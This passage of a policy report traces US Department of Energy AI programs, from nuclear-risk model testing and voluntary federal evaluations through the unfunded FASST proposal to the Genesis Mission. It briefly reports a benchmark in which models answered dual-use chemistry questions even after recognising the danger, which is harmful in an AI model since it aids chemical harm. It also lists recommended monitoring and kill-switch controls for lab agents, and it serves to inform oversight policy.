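DOE also had to consider the risks of energy companies using AI. In 2024 it completed an initial assessment of AI's possible risks and benefits for critical energy infrastructure. The department's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists this assessment among its tasks under Biden's order. Unlike the tests at the NNSA and Los Alamos, which examined individual models, the assessment covered a whole industry.

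Practical testing came later, in April 2026, when DOE's energy cybersecurity office and Livermore launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which evaluates models that help plan and run energy systems and manage the grid, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). DOE has an advantage in this work because it already works with energy companies on cybersecurity.

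### Voluntary, secret and dependent on companies

Companies took part in these tests by choice, so one with a dangerous model could refuse. AISI's early agreements did not cover every leading developer. Supporters can point out that voluntary testing began quickly and without a new law. Companies also had reasons to cooperate, since Anthropic and its competitors were seeking government contracts and a good relationship with the NNSA could help. But a company that hopes to win customers this way has little reason to publicize bad results.

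DOE doesn't need a company's permission to test open-weight models, and the 2024 memorandum specifically included them. If a test finds a risk, though, a classifier like Anthropic's would not help, because a company can't monitor copies that people run on their own computers.

Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because if the NNSA published a list of the nuclear questions that a model answered correctly, weapon builders would know which answers to trust. But the NNSA could safely publish more than it has, such as how many models it tested, how long the tests took, and whether companies fixed the problems it found. Without this information, the public can't tell whether the program is working.

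The testers also depend on companies for access and technical help. Anthropic designed the classifier and reported its error rates, although the NNSA checked the labels. At Los Alamos, publishing each participant's results lets readers judge for themselves, which is a good safeguard against undue influence from OpenAI.

CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that when the laboratories share data and systems with AI companies, hackers have more places to attack. Testing on isolated, classified computers reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. The laboratories also have to protect the companies' unreleased models, which are valuable targets.

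### What survived the change of government

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything the government had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). This put the testing program in doubt, but the NNSA kept working with Anthropic, and they announced the classifier that August.

In June 2025 AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued to lead TRAINS. By May 2026 the taskforce included more than ten agencies. Leading American AI companies also agreed to let the government evaluate their models through TRAINS before release.

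By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, published the first test from its partnership with the center. The test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tried it on about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Even when models recognized that a question could be dangerous, they usually answered it. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, so in this case it turned to a company for work close to what the 2024 memorandum had asked of DOE.

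Trump's own system for testing leading models, which he created on 2 June 2026, gives DOE no specific role. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) told the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency to lead the design of a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
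2. The NSA's director decides, using classified tests.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, and it rules out using this process to create a mandatory license for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the process could miss risks if developers don't take part or 30 days is too short. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

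DOE is absent partly because the order focuses on hacking, and the NSA is the natural agency to judge cyberattacks. That focus also means the newest federal testing process does not cover the nuclear risks DOE knows best. DOE can still take part through TRAINS and work directly with companies. In a separate memorandum on 5 June, Trump told the energy secretary and three other officials to help industry protect data centers and advanced AI. That help could include joint testing.

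The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors. DOE's contractor-run laboratories belong to the same legal category, but the four centers it names, including MITRE's national security center and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for the Department of Defense.

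## The 2024 FASST proposal

In May 2024, DOE proposed the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) program. It would have built AI models for research and national security, along with the datasets and supercomputers they needed. Two senators introduced a bill to authorize $12 billion for the program over five years, but the Senate never voted on it, and FASST never got a budget of its own.

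### How the proposal became public

Laboratory staff were promoting the idea in Congress by the summer of 2023. *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor 2023) reported that they were using that year's planning report to brief senators. Stevens told ASCAC that the program could be several times as large as the Exascale Computing Project, or more. The name FASST was in use by September, when a policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists endorsed the program in a statement to the Senate energy committee. *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role* (Kaushik 2023) described it as a multi-billion-dollar annual program.

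Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST at an AI exhibition in Washington the following May. He asked the audience to imagine a version of ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". Helena Fu, the head of CET, said in the Axios article *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* that the program would tackle problems that companies couldn't or wouldn't invest in.

On 16 July, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" but gave no cost or schedule. In September, the Department of Energy (2024) asked the public for advice on questions it had left open, including which scientific data to convert into tokens first, how to share models without endangering national security, and what role companies should play.

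### The four parts

The most detailed plan is in slides Stevens showed ASCAC in May 2024. He called it a sketch, so its numbers were his own targets, not department commitments.

The work would start with DOE's hundreds of petabytes of data from experiments and simulations, much of it in forms unsuitable for training. Staff would clean and label this data, convert it into tokens, and set some aside for testing. Stevens aimed for 1,000 trillion tokens in five years, about 67 times as many as he said OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Fusion, cosmology and nuclear reactors would each supply 100 trillion, biology and chemistry 35 trillion each, and computer science 3 trillion. The figures for the 15 fields add up to exactly 1,000 trillion, which suggests that Stevens chose the total first and then divided it.

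DOE would buy AI computers separate from its general scientific supercomputers. A few sites would train models, and about ten would run the trained models for users. The long-term goal was 1,000 "AI exaflops" from 100 megawatts. If Stevens meant 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 70 times Frontier's maximum speed, using four times its power.

Some models would be for open science and others for national security, trained partly on classified data. Stevens gave 11 examples, on subjects such as materials, particle physics, the electricity grid and nuclear security. One of them would learn from scientific papers and computer code, suggest hypotheses, and manage exchanges among the other models. To count as trustworthy, a model would have to give reproducible results, obey the laws of physics where necessary, explain its conclusions, and resist attempts to extract restricted information.

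The last part was applications, in which teams would adapt the models to particular jobs, such as designing a battery material or controlling a reactor. Some applications would run automated experiments, which would produce data for training the next models.

This arrangement made the program depend on the data, and Stevens warned that all of it would slow down if tokens did not arrive on schedule. The risk was real because Argonne's AuroraGPT team was finding it hard just to extract clean text from scientific papers.

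| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models | Applications | AI exaflops | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The rule of thumb for training gives a rough check on these targets. A model with a trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens would need:

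6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>14</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

At 30% of maximum speed, the machines planned for 2028 would take about two and a half years to train eight such models, or four and a half months if each model used only 15 trillion tokens. The machines planned for 2030 could train 12 of the larger models in about nine months. Stevens expected only about 100 trillion tokens in total during the first few years, so computing would have grown at roughly the same pace as the data. The plan was internally consistent, but it assumed that DOE could expand its AI computing 50-fold in four years.

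The American Institute of Physics's *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) also reported Stevens's estimate that FASST would need about 2,000 more staff, with around 100 people developing and testing each model. He thought DOE should eventually be able to serve 200,000 researchers a day, ten times the number of users targeted for 2030.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

Senators Joe Manchin, an independent from West Virginia, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act on 10 July 2024. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, more than twice ASCR's 2024 budget. *Manchin's new AI research bill* (Axios, 2024) noted that the bill would also give CET a basis in law and require a strategy for using AI in the energy sector.

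Congress usually funds a program in two steps. An authorization law creates the program and sets an amount that Congress may later give it. An appropriations law, normally passed each year, lets the agency spend money. Congress can appropriate less than the authorized amount, or nothing, as often happens with science programs. Even if the bill had passed unchanged, DOE would still have had to secure its $2.4 billion from the appropriations committees every year.

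Congress considered much smaller amounts within months. The House version, reproduced in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), offered an eighth as much per year and did not mention FASST by name. The Senate energy committee then replaced the original Senate bill's text. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) contains both Senate versions.

| | Senate bill, July 2024 | House bill, September 2024 | Senate committee version, November 2024 |
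|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized for AI | $2.4 billion a year for five years | $300 million a year for six years | No amount |
| Research centers | At least 8, with at least $30 million a year each | At least 2 institutes | At least 8, with no amount |
| New researchers | At least 500 | No number | At least 500 |

The committee version kept the program, the centers and the hiring target but removed the money for them. It authorized funds only for a new section on screening foreign visitors to the laboratories. The committee put the bill on the Senate's calendar on 21 November, and FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) shows no further action. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

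DOE's regular budget request for fiscal year 2025 was smaller, at $455 million for AI across all its programs, 53% more than the department had spent in 2023. Kaushik, who had moved to a consulting firm, told Axios that this was only a starting point and that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. In March 2025, Congress passed a full-year budget law that kept most federal programs close to their 2024 funding and did not create a separate budget for FASST.

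### The case for a government program

Stevens argued that companies would not build the models DOE needed. The laboratories had asked them, he told ASCAC, and they were interested but "can't afford to do it". It is hard to believe that they literally could not afford it, given how much OpenAI alone was spending on computing. Stevens was more convincing on priorities, because a company with limited chips and staff can earn more from a general assistant than from a model of particle accelerators, which has few potential customers.

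Still, companies were already building some scientific models. Stevens's own slides included MatterGen, a Microsoft model that designs materials, and DOE was promoting a battery material, developed with Microsoft, that uses 70% less lithium. The argument is stronger for subjects with little commercial value or with secret data, such as nuclear weapons, than for drugs and materials, where a good model could make money.

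Charles Yang, a policy adviser at CET, said in the interview with Latitude Media that industry was concentrating on large language models, while automated experiments also need robots, scientific instruments and people who can make them work together. This was a narrower and better reason for DOE to lead than a general claim that companies were neglecting science, because the department owns many of those instruments.

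DOE's other main argument was foreign competition. In its FASST fact sheet, DOE warned that "foreign adversaries are investing in AI at scale" (quoted in Dabbs, 2024, *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*). Stevens described a contest among Western democracies, oil-rich states, and China and Russia, but said nobody could work out exactly what the oil-rich states were doing. Rivals' general spending on AI was a good reason for concern, but it did not show that they were ahead in scientific models or that FASST was the right size.

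### What critics and commenters said

The most thorough public criticism came from Glenn Lockwood, who had left a DOE laboratory and was working in the AI infrastructure industry. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* (Lockwood, 2024), his personal response to the department's questions, he objected that DOE had not made clear what it meant by a foundation model. Its experts talked about models with trillions of parameters, but supported their case with scientific models that had only a few billion and took a couple of hours to train. Lockwood thought the department had to choose between the two kinds of model because they have little in common.

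The Senate bill added to this confusion. It defined a foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters and can perform, perhaps after modification, tasks that pose a serious security risk. AuroraGPT's finished model, with seven billion parameters, would not have qualified, and neither would the version of Argonne's weather model, AERIS, that competed with Google DeepMind.

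Fu and Stevens had addressed part of this problem in May 2024, months before Lockwood wrote. Fu said FASST was less about the models behind chatbots and more about models that use "the language of biology or chemistry or physics", and Stevens warned in slides against limiting the program to foundation models. These statements made the purpose clearer, but the published targets were still for the number of models, computing speed and the number of users. They did not include a scientific result that Congress could use to judge whether the money was well spent.

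Lockwood argued that DOE could no longer steer the market for AI chips. Four customers accounted for almost half of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter, and each bought more than DOE's computing programs could. He advised DOE to adopt the industry's methods wherever possible and to ask what scientists could achieve with 16-bit arithmetic before insisting on 64-bit machines. This is good advice for training models and for some simulations, but other simulations still need 64-bit precision.

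Lockwood also questioned why AI companies would want to work with DOE, since they already had their own missions and plenty of demand for their chips. Within four months, however, OpenAI had agreed to install a model at Los Alamos, and OpenAI and Anthropic had joined the laboratories' AI Jam. The companies wanted expert feedback and government customers, even if they didn't need DOE's money.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) supported FASST and the bill but wanted DOE to rely more on commercial cloud services. SIIA (2024) argued that DOE could not reach the planned scale without them and should use several providers to avoid depending on one. Its members include software companies that could benefit from such a policy, but DOE clearly needed more capacity, as Stevens had warned when he argued for separate AI machines. SIIA agreed with DOE that the market had neglected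 foundation models for science.

FASST overlapped with the National AI Research Resource pilot, which the National Science Foundation was already running. The House bill would have required DOE to coordinate its shared resources with the foundation and avoid unnecessary duplication. Lockwood saw an advantage in cooperation because agencies buying together could give chip companies a stronger reason to meet scientists' needs. DOE's best argument for its own program was that it combined classified data, experimental facilities and large computers, which the foundation did not. This argument was weaker for ordinary computing grants and training courses.

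**Energy use.** DOE promised very efficient AI supercomputers, but Lockwood replied that location also mattered. He roughly estimated that a 20-megawatt machine in California causes about the same carbon emissions as a 9-megawatt machine in New Mexico, because the states generate electricity differently. He compared DOE unfavorably with technology companies that had set targets for net-zero emissions. Even at the efficiency Stevens hoped for, FASST's machines would have needed 100 megawatts by 2030.

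**Openness and secrecy.** Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, asked DOE to make the program "public" by default and emphasized open-source software and competition. Public Knowledge's *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) supported FASST as a way to build public AI infrastructure. But a model trained on secrets can't be public, and Kaushik warned that it could give adversaries "a single point of attack" for stealing classified data. Stevens's plan addressed this conflict by separating open and classified models, and the Senate bill required cybersecurity measures. Separation would keep the secrets from ordinary users, but a spy who reached the classified model could still learn a great deal from it.

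These critics mostly wanted DOE to change FASST rather than cancel it. Lockwood was more skeptical in *government's role in AI*, his notes for an unfinished article. He doubted that government could add much to large language models, partly because unstable budgets drive away staff and business partners, but he still saw a government role in AI for science, safety and security.

### Why Congress did not fund it

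In 2023, before DOE announced FASST, Congress capped federal spending, and both chambers proposed cutting ASCR's budget by 5%. Dan Reed, who chaired ASCAC, said the "only viable strategy" was emergency money outside the normal budget process. Stevens hoped for a special appropriation as early as fiscal year 2024, perhaps through a successor to the CHIPS and Science Act, but it never came. In October 2023, Biden ordered DOE to pursue many of the same goals using money it already had.

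The political timing was also poor. Manchin and Murkowski introduced their bill less than four months before a presidential election, and the committee sent it to the full Senate only six weeks before the Congress ended. DOE was still collecting opinions in December, when its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) reopened the comment period because of "overwhelming public interest" and set a new deadline of 17 February 2025, four weeks after Trump took office.

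The committee did not publish a report explaining why it removed the $12 billion. It probably did so because a bill without a dollar figure was easier to pass under the spending caps. There is no evidence that the public criticism influenced the decision. Most of the comments were due on 11 November, ten days before the committee released its version, and they went to DOE rather than to Congress.

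The change of president probably ended the FASST name, but it does not explain why Congress had provided no money during the previous year. In late 2024, Fu and Yang thought the idea might survive, noting that people close to the incoming administration were calling for a "Manhattan Project for AI". Fu said its urgency and scale matched what DOE was already trying to do.

### What DOE started with existing money

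Parts of the plan went ahead on a much smaller scale. The NNSA was already testing commercial models, and Argonne was using its discretionary money for AuroraGPT. DOE also held a competition called Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Science, which funded projects for up to three years. The website fornl.info lists three with leaders at Oak Ridge:

- SciGPT, a foundation model for scientific machine learning
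- AI tools to help people write software for supercomputers
- methods for training a shared model without moving private data between sites

These projects covered three of FASST's four parts, but none had the money to build a new computer. DOE turned to the chip companies for that in 2025. The same year, a budget law provided money for AI-ready data and automated laboratories. The Department of Energy's *HR1 FY2025 AI investments* includes a project on autonomous laboratories for biology, and Stevens was among the scientists selected to lead it.

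## What the Genesis Mission took from the earlier programs

President Trump signed the Genesis Mission order ten months after the FASST bill expired in Congress. The order does not mention FASST, but much of what it requires was already in FASST's plans, and DOE had begun paying for some of it before Trump signed. Some parts of Genesis share an award, machine or scientist with the earlier work, while others resemble it only in design or wording.

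### What the order requires

Under the text in the Federal Register, the energy secretary must build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system with six components:

- supercomputers and secure cloud services for training models, running simulations and inference
- software for analyzing results and automating research, including AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own
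- predictive models, simulations and design tools
- foundation models for particular scientific fields
- secure access to government, company and computer-generated data
- tools for automated experiments and manufacturing

The order also sets a timetable:

| Date in 2026 | Energy secretary's task |
|---|---|
| 23 January | Propose at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
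| 24 March | Identify the first datasets and models, and plan how to add outside data |
| 22 July | Review laboratories and factories that AI could direct |
| 21 August | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November | Send the president the first yearly report |

Most of these tasks are lists, plans and reviews, which DOE could finish without new money. The August task involves a working system, but the secretary only has to "seek to demonstrate" an initial version of it.

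The order provides no money, and seven of its clauses make the work depend on available appropriations. FASST also lacked funding, but its supporters asked Congress for money first, while Trump started Genesis with what DOE already had.

| | FASST, as proposed in 2024 | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,000 trillion tokens in five years | Government, company and computer-generated data, with no target for the amount |
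| Computing | New AI machines reaching 1,000 "AI exaflops" by 2030 | Existing supercomputers, commercial clouds and new machines shared with companies |
| Models | 12 foundation models by 2030, some open and some classified | Foundation models for each field, plus AI agents |
| Applications | 60 by 2030 | 26 challenges, with 297 projects in the first year |
| Partnerships | DOE asked the public what role companies should play | Agreements with 24 organizations within a month |
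| Safety testing | Models had to meet a definition of "trustworthy" | Security rules for data and users, but no tests for dangerous abilities |
| Leadership | DOE, through CET | The president's science adviser overall, and the energy secretary within DOE |
| Money | $2.4 billion a year in the original Senate bill, which never passed | None in the order, and mostly existing budgets since |

FASST's numerical targets come from Stevens's 2024 sketch, so the table compares one planner's hopes with an official order and a year of work. The two programs are still broadly similar in the first four rows. They differ more in who leads them, how companies take part and how they treat safety.

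### Awards, machines and people that carried over

On 10 December 2025, 16 days after the order, DOE announced over $320 million in Genesis awards to begin building the platform (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). DOE did not run a scientific competition of that size in 16 days, which would have been too little time. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the package seemed to combine new work with existing plans, and that some of the competitions had opened in 2024.

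The clearest example is Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing (SciDAC), an existing DOE program for scientific software and methods. It accounts for $79 million of the package, about a quarter, in Lockwood's breakdown. The Department of Energy's call for proposals, *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing (SciDAC) Institutes* (2024), dates from 19 December 2024, a month before President Biden left office, so it could not have been written with Genesis in mind.

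Two smaller awards matter more to the platform. Argonne received $30 million to run the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which prepares data and develops methods that many scientific models can share. Four laboratories received $40 million for the American Science Cloud. On 22 August 2025, three months before the order, DOE issued both calls, *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (2025) and *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)* (2025), and gave laboratories only 24 days to apply.

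Both calls carried out the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that Trump had signed in July 2025. The act gave DOE $150 million to work toward "self-improving" AI models for science, mainly by cleaning and preparing scientific data, and gave the NNSA another $115 million to use AI in its missions. It also defined the American Science Cloud. Congress had therefore approved and begun to fund two central parts of the platform four months before the president ordered DOE to build it.

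Even if DOE had spent the law's entire $150 million on the awards it announced in December, at least $170 million would have had to come from other budgets. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* confirms that most of the mission's early funding came from DOE's regular appropriations.

ModCon's call refers laboratories to the 2020 town hall report and the 2023 planning report for the kinds of AI model they might build. The American Science Cloud builds on an ASCR program called Integrated Research Infrastructure, according to the DOE Office of Science, and its first partners include the computing centers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley.

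Genesis also inherited machines from the earlier programs. In *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (2025), the mission's leader told Congress that Genesis would draw on decades of DOE investment. His examples, all of which predate the order, included the Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan supercomputers; the new computers DOE had announced earlier that year; and OpenAI's model on the NNSA's classified network.

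The Genesis Mission also took some of its research from the earlier programs. By March 2026, DOE listed ten projects already under way. One was on autonomous laboratories for biology, the subject of an award that Stevens was helping to lead. Another aimed to give several laboratories shared AI software for running particle accelerators, and it won a larger Genesis award that October.

### Designs that DOE used again

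Genesis has five technical teams, for data, infrastructure, models, national challenges and partnerships, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026). The first four closely match the four parts of FASST.

Sharing these components is only modest evidence of reuse, because any large AI program needs data, computers, models and something to use them for. Two more specific similarities make reuse likely. In Stevens's plan, automated experiments would produce data to train the next models, and Genesis is similarly supposed to improve by feeding results from the challenges back into the platform. Both programs also separate open models from classified ones.

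The plans for data go back further, to problems scientists raised at DOE's 2019 data roundtable. ModCon has a team to set common standards, find out which instruments can supply the data model builders need, and advise DOE on what to collect. A second team runs experiments to measure which uses of AI speed up research, something the earlier planners had mostly assumed.

The main Genesis competition also revived several ideas from the 2022 workshops. Its 21 topics include autonomous laboratories, materials with chosen properties, and the translation of old simulation codes. These correspond to three of the six uses of AI around which the workshops were organized.

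The list of challenges may have a more direct origin in late 2024, when, according to a slide from Argonne National Laboratory, several parts of DOE submitted 134 ideas for "AI Lighthouse" challenges. Reviewers supposedly chose 33, merged overlapping ones to leave 26, and then settled on the 21 competition topics. If so, Genesis inherited its agenda from an exercise that began under Biden. The slide looks partly machine-compiled and cites a recovered archive, so it isn't strong evidence by itself. But *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang 2026) noted that DOE was still using the name "lighthouse challenges" shortly before it published the final list. IFP also found that the challenges came largely from existing laboratory projects. For example, the one on cheaper nuclear energy builds on Idaho National Laboratory's work on digital twins, which are computer models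 that imitate a real machine or process.

### Resemblances that prove little

DOE had promised that FASST would build the world's most powerful scientific AI systems. Gil promised that the Genesis platform would be "the most complex and powerful scientific instrument ever built". Government programs often make such claims, so the similar wording doesn't show that Gil's claim came from FASST.

Even the central idea of a shared platform had more than one possible source. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) thought it echoed a proposal from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology for secure, centralized research infrastructure. The revived AITO's plan for a Scientific Superintelligence Lab had similar aims. By 2025 many people in Washington wanted to combine scientific data, computers and automated laboratories.

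Gil's measures of success also resembled Stevens's targets, though Gil may have chosen them because they were obvious. He told the House Science Committee that DOE would look at computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and how many scientists adopted them. Like Stevens's targets, most of these measures don't track scientific results.

### What was new

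**AI agents** have a much larger role in the Genesis Mission than in FASST, where one of Stevens's 11 example models would have managed exchanges among the others. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that DOE already had workflows in which a scientist asks a question and software reserves time on a supercomputer, waits for the results, analyzes them, starts an experiment and uses the outcome to decide what to do next.

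Agents that control equipment or spend scarce computing time can do real damage. Slides from a Genesis working meeting, in the Argonne National Laboratory presentation, recommend stricter controls as the stakes rise:

| Type of work | Minimum controls |
|---|---|
| Searching papers, exploring data, helping with code | Activity logs, a spending limit and a list of permitted tools |
| Multi-step analysis or a series of simulations | A person reviews the plan and approves costly steps |
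| Repeated, well-tested procedures | Fixed software versions and tests after every change |
| Work with instruments or physical systems | A fixed protocol, independent monitoring and a kill switch |

The meeting also recommended keeping a record of each serious run, including the agent's plan, the tools it used, its errors and any human corrections. Another scientist could then check how the agent reached its result. These are recommendations in the slides, not requirements for every Genesis project.

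**Robotic laboratories** were already a goal in the 2020 report's chapter on chemistry and materials, but Genesis added a deadline and money. The December package included 14 projects on robotics and automation. In October 2026 DOE added $30 million over three years for four laboratory testbeds, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). By then, companies such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs were raising large sums for automated laboratories, so DOE was no longer nearly alone in the field.

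**Quantum computing** was a minor subject in the AI plans of 2019 to 2024. The Genesis order makes quantum information science a priority, and two of the competition's topics concern it. This addition broadened the mission but did not make the AI work easier. IFP objects that people often confuse quantum computing with AI, although it is a separate field with few practical uses so far.

FASST was a DOE proposal, and CET had no authority over anyone else's data or laboratories. Genesis has a wider reach than FASST because the White House leads it. More than 15 federal agencies were taking part by July 2026, according to NASA. But the order does not give the science adviser a budget for the mission, so other agencies still decide how much of their own money to contribute.

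The order's deadlines were also new. Stevens had yearly targets, but nobody was obliged to meet them. Gil met the directors of all 17 laboratories every week to check progress, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*.

### What faded

The order covers security at length, including cybersecurity, classification, export controls and the vetting of users, but it does not address the reproducible, explainable results that FASST's planners had wanted from trustworthy models.

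Some of this work continued in ModCon. The August 2025 call for the consortium encouraged laboratories to develop methods for explaining models' results and showing how uncertain those results are. The consortium's March 2026 plan included teams for model evaluation and for safety and security. Scientists need reliable models whatever the president's priorities are, so it is not surprising that the work continued even though the order didn't mention it.

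The Genesis order contains nothing like the weapons-risk testing that Biden had assigned to DOE. One of the mission's 26 challenges is to use AI to protect nuclear materials from proliferation, but it does not involve testing whether AI itself poses a threat. The NNSA's work with Anthropic and DOE's role in the TRAINS taskforce continued outside the mission. When members of Congress asked Gil about uncontrolled agents and about adversaries copying Genesis models, he promised strong protection but said success depended on the country's ability to "execute and run faster".

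Clean energy is no longer a stated goal. The order refers to "energy dominance" and lists nuclear fission and fusion among its priority technologies, but not wind or solar power. DOE still funds low-carbon research under other names. One Genesis award supports better use of geothermal energy, and another supports a fusion machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building.

### Other influences on the order

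The earlier programs explain much of what DOE is building, but not why the president made it a national mission in November 2025. One documented influence on that decision is the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for investment in AI for science and is cited in the order establishing the mission. The details of the platform are much closer to the laboratories' plans and the budget law than to the Action Plan.

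Gil joined DOE in September 2025, after Trump had signed the budget law and DOE had issued its calls for ModCon and the American Science Cloud, so he could not have originated either one. The emphasis on quantum computing does fit his background, since he spent more than two decades at IBM and led its research division, which worked on both quantum computers and AI under him. *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* (2025), published four days after the order, again groups AI, quantum computing and supercomputing together. The fast pace and weekly meetings also seem to reflect his way of working.

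By 18 December 2025, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed agreements to take part in the Genesis Mission, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). The agreements show that companies saw something to gain from the mission, but they came after the order and don't prove that companies helped write it. Company influence is more visible in the deals for Lux, Equinox and Solstice, which DOE announced a month before the order.

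### Results by late 2026

DOE published its 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, six more than the order's minimum and roughly on schedule. Some have more concrete targets than any FASST published. DOE wants AI to help deliver nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. For the electricity grid, it wants planners and operators to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster.

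IFP still thought 26 challenges were too many, since the administration's favorite comparison was the Manhattan Project, which had one goal. It also pointed out that the competition's 21 topics only partly matched the challenges. One reason is that the NNSA is handling the security challenges separately. Choosing fewer challenges would have been difficult because each laboratory and its representatives in Congress want a share of the work.

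The competition for research teams opened in March with $293 million. DOE received more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times its previous record, as Gil told Axios for *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*. On 22 July it selected 278:

| Lead organization | Projects |
|---|---|
| Universities | 168 |
| National laboratories | 87 |
| Companies | 19 |
| Nonprofit organizations | 4 |

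The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on faster and cheaper nuclear facilities, according to the Department of Energy's (DOE's) *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). In October, DOE chose 12 larger projects worth $159 million and six small ones, bringing its first-year total to 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

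DOE funded fewer than 6% of the proposals and rejected those of more than 4,700 teams. The number of proposals shows that many scientists want to use AI, or at least want research money when other sources are shrinking. The competition spread the work well beyond the national laboratories, which had won most of the December awards.

DOE does not appear to have announced whether it gave the platform demonstration due by 21 August. Parts of the system were working by then, since the American Science Cloud could send jobs to three computing centers in May. In July DOE promised the winning teams access to AI agents, companies' models and supercomputers through the platform. That may have been enough to meet the order's requirement for an "initial operating capability", which the order does not define. The first yearly report was due on 24 November and should cover the platform's status, but the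 order does not require DOE to publish it.

It's too early to look for a doubling of scientific productivity. At the mission's first anniversary, the first 278 projects were four months past selection, and the small ones have nine months to show that their approach is promising. DOE also has to decide how to measure productivity. In October 2026 it announced a program in metascience, the study of how research works, to support the productivity goal it had set 11 months earlier.

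### The dispute over research money

The headline sums for Genesis are much larger than the $293 million that DOE offered to research teams in its competition. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion, about 17 times as much. Most of that must be other spending that agencies now count toward the mission. Partners promised more than $800 million, according to the Department of Energy (2026), but this includes computing credits, access to models and staff expertise as well as cash. The value of the non-cash contributions depends heavily on the prices that the companies put on them.

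Lockwood argues that DOE has mostly "recolored" existing money as Genesis funding. The claim is well supported for the December 2025 package, because the SciDAC competition predates the mission. Relabeling an award does little harm to the scientists who win it, but it makes the mission look bigger than it is.

Lockwood's claim about the $293 million is more serious. He believes DOE took the money from its program offices' research budgets and then made scientists in those fields compete to get it back. Physicists whose work doesn't suit AI could lose funding to those whose work does. Lockwood does not document the transfers, but IFP's account of where the money came from is consistent with his.

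In an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He has also asked Congress for more research money and for a bipartisan law to keep the mission going after this administration. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reported Gil's view that the government has too little AI computing power and no time to waste.

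The administration's budgets make Gil's position harder to defend. The administration proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science for fiscal year 2026, and for 2027 it tried to pay for the new AI and quantum office with money from the Office of Science. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of a wider federal research program, not a replacement for other agencies' work.
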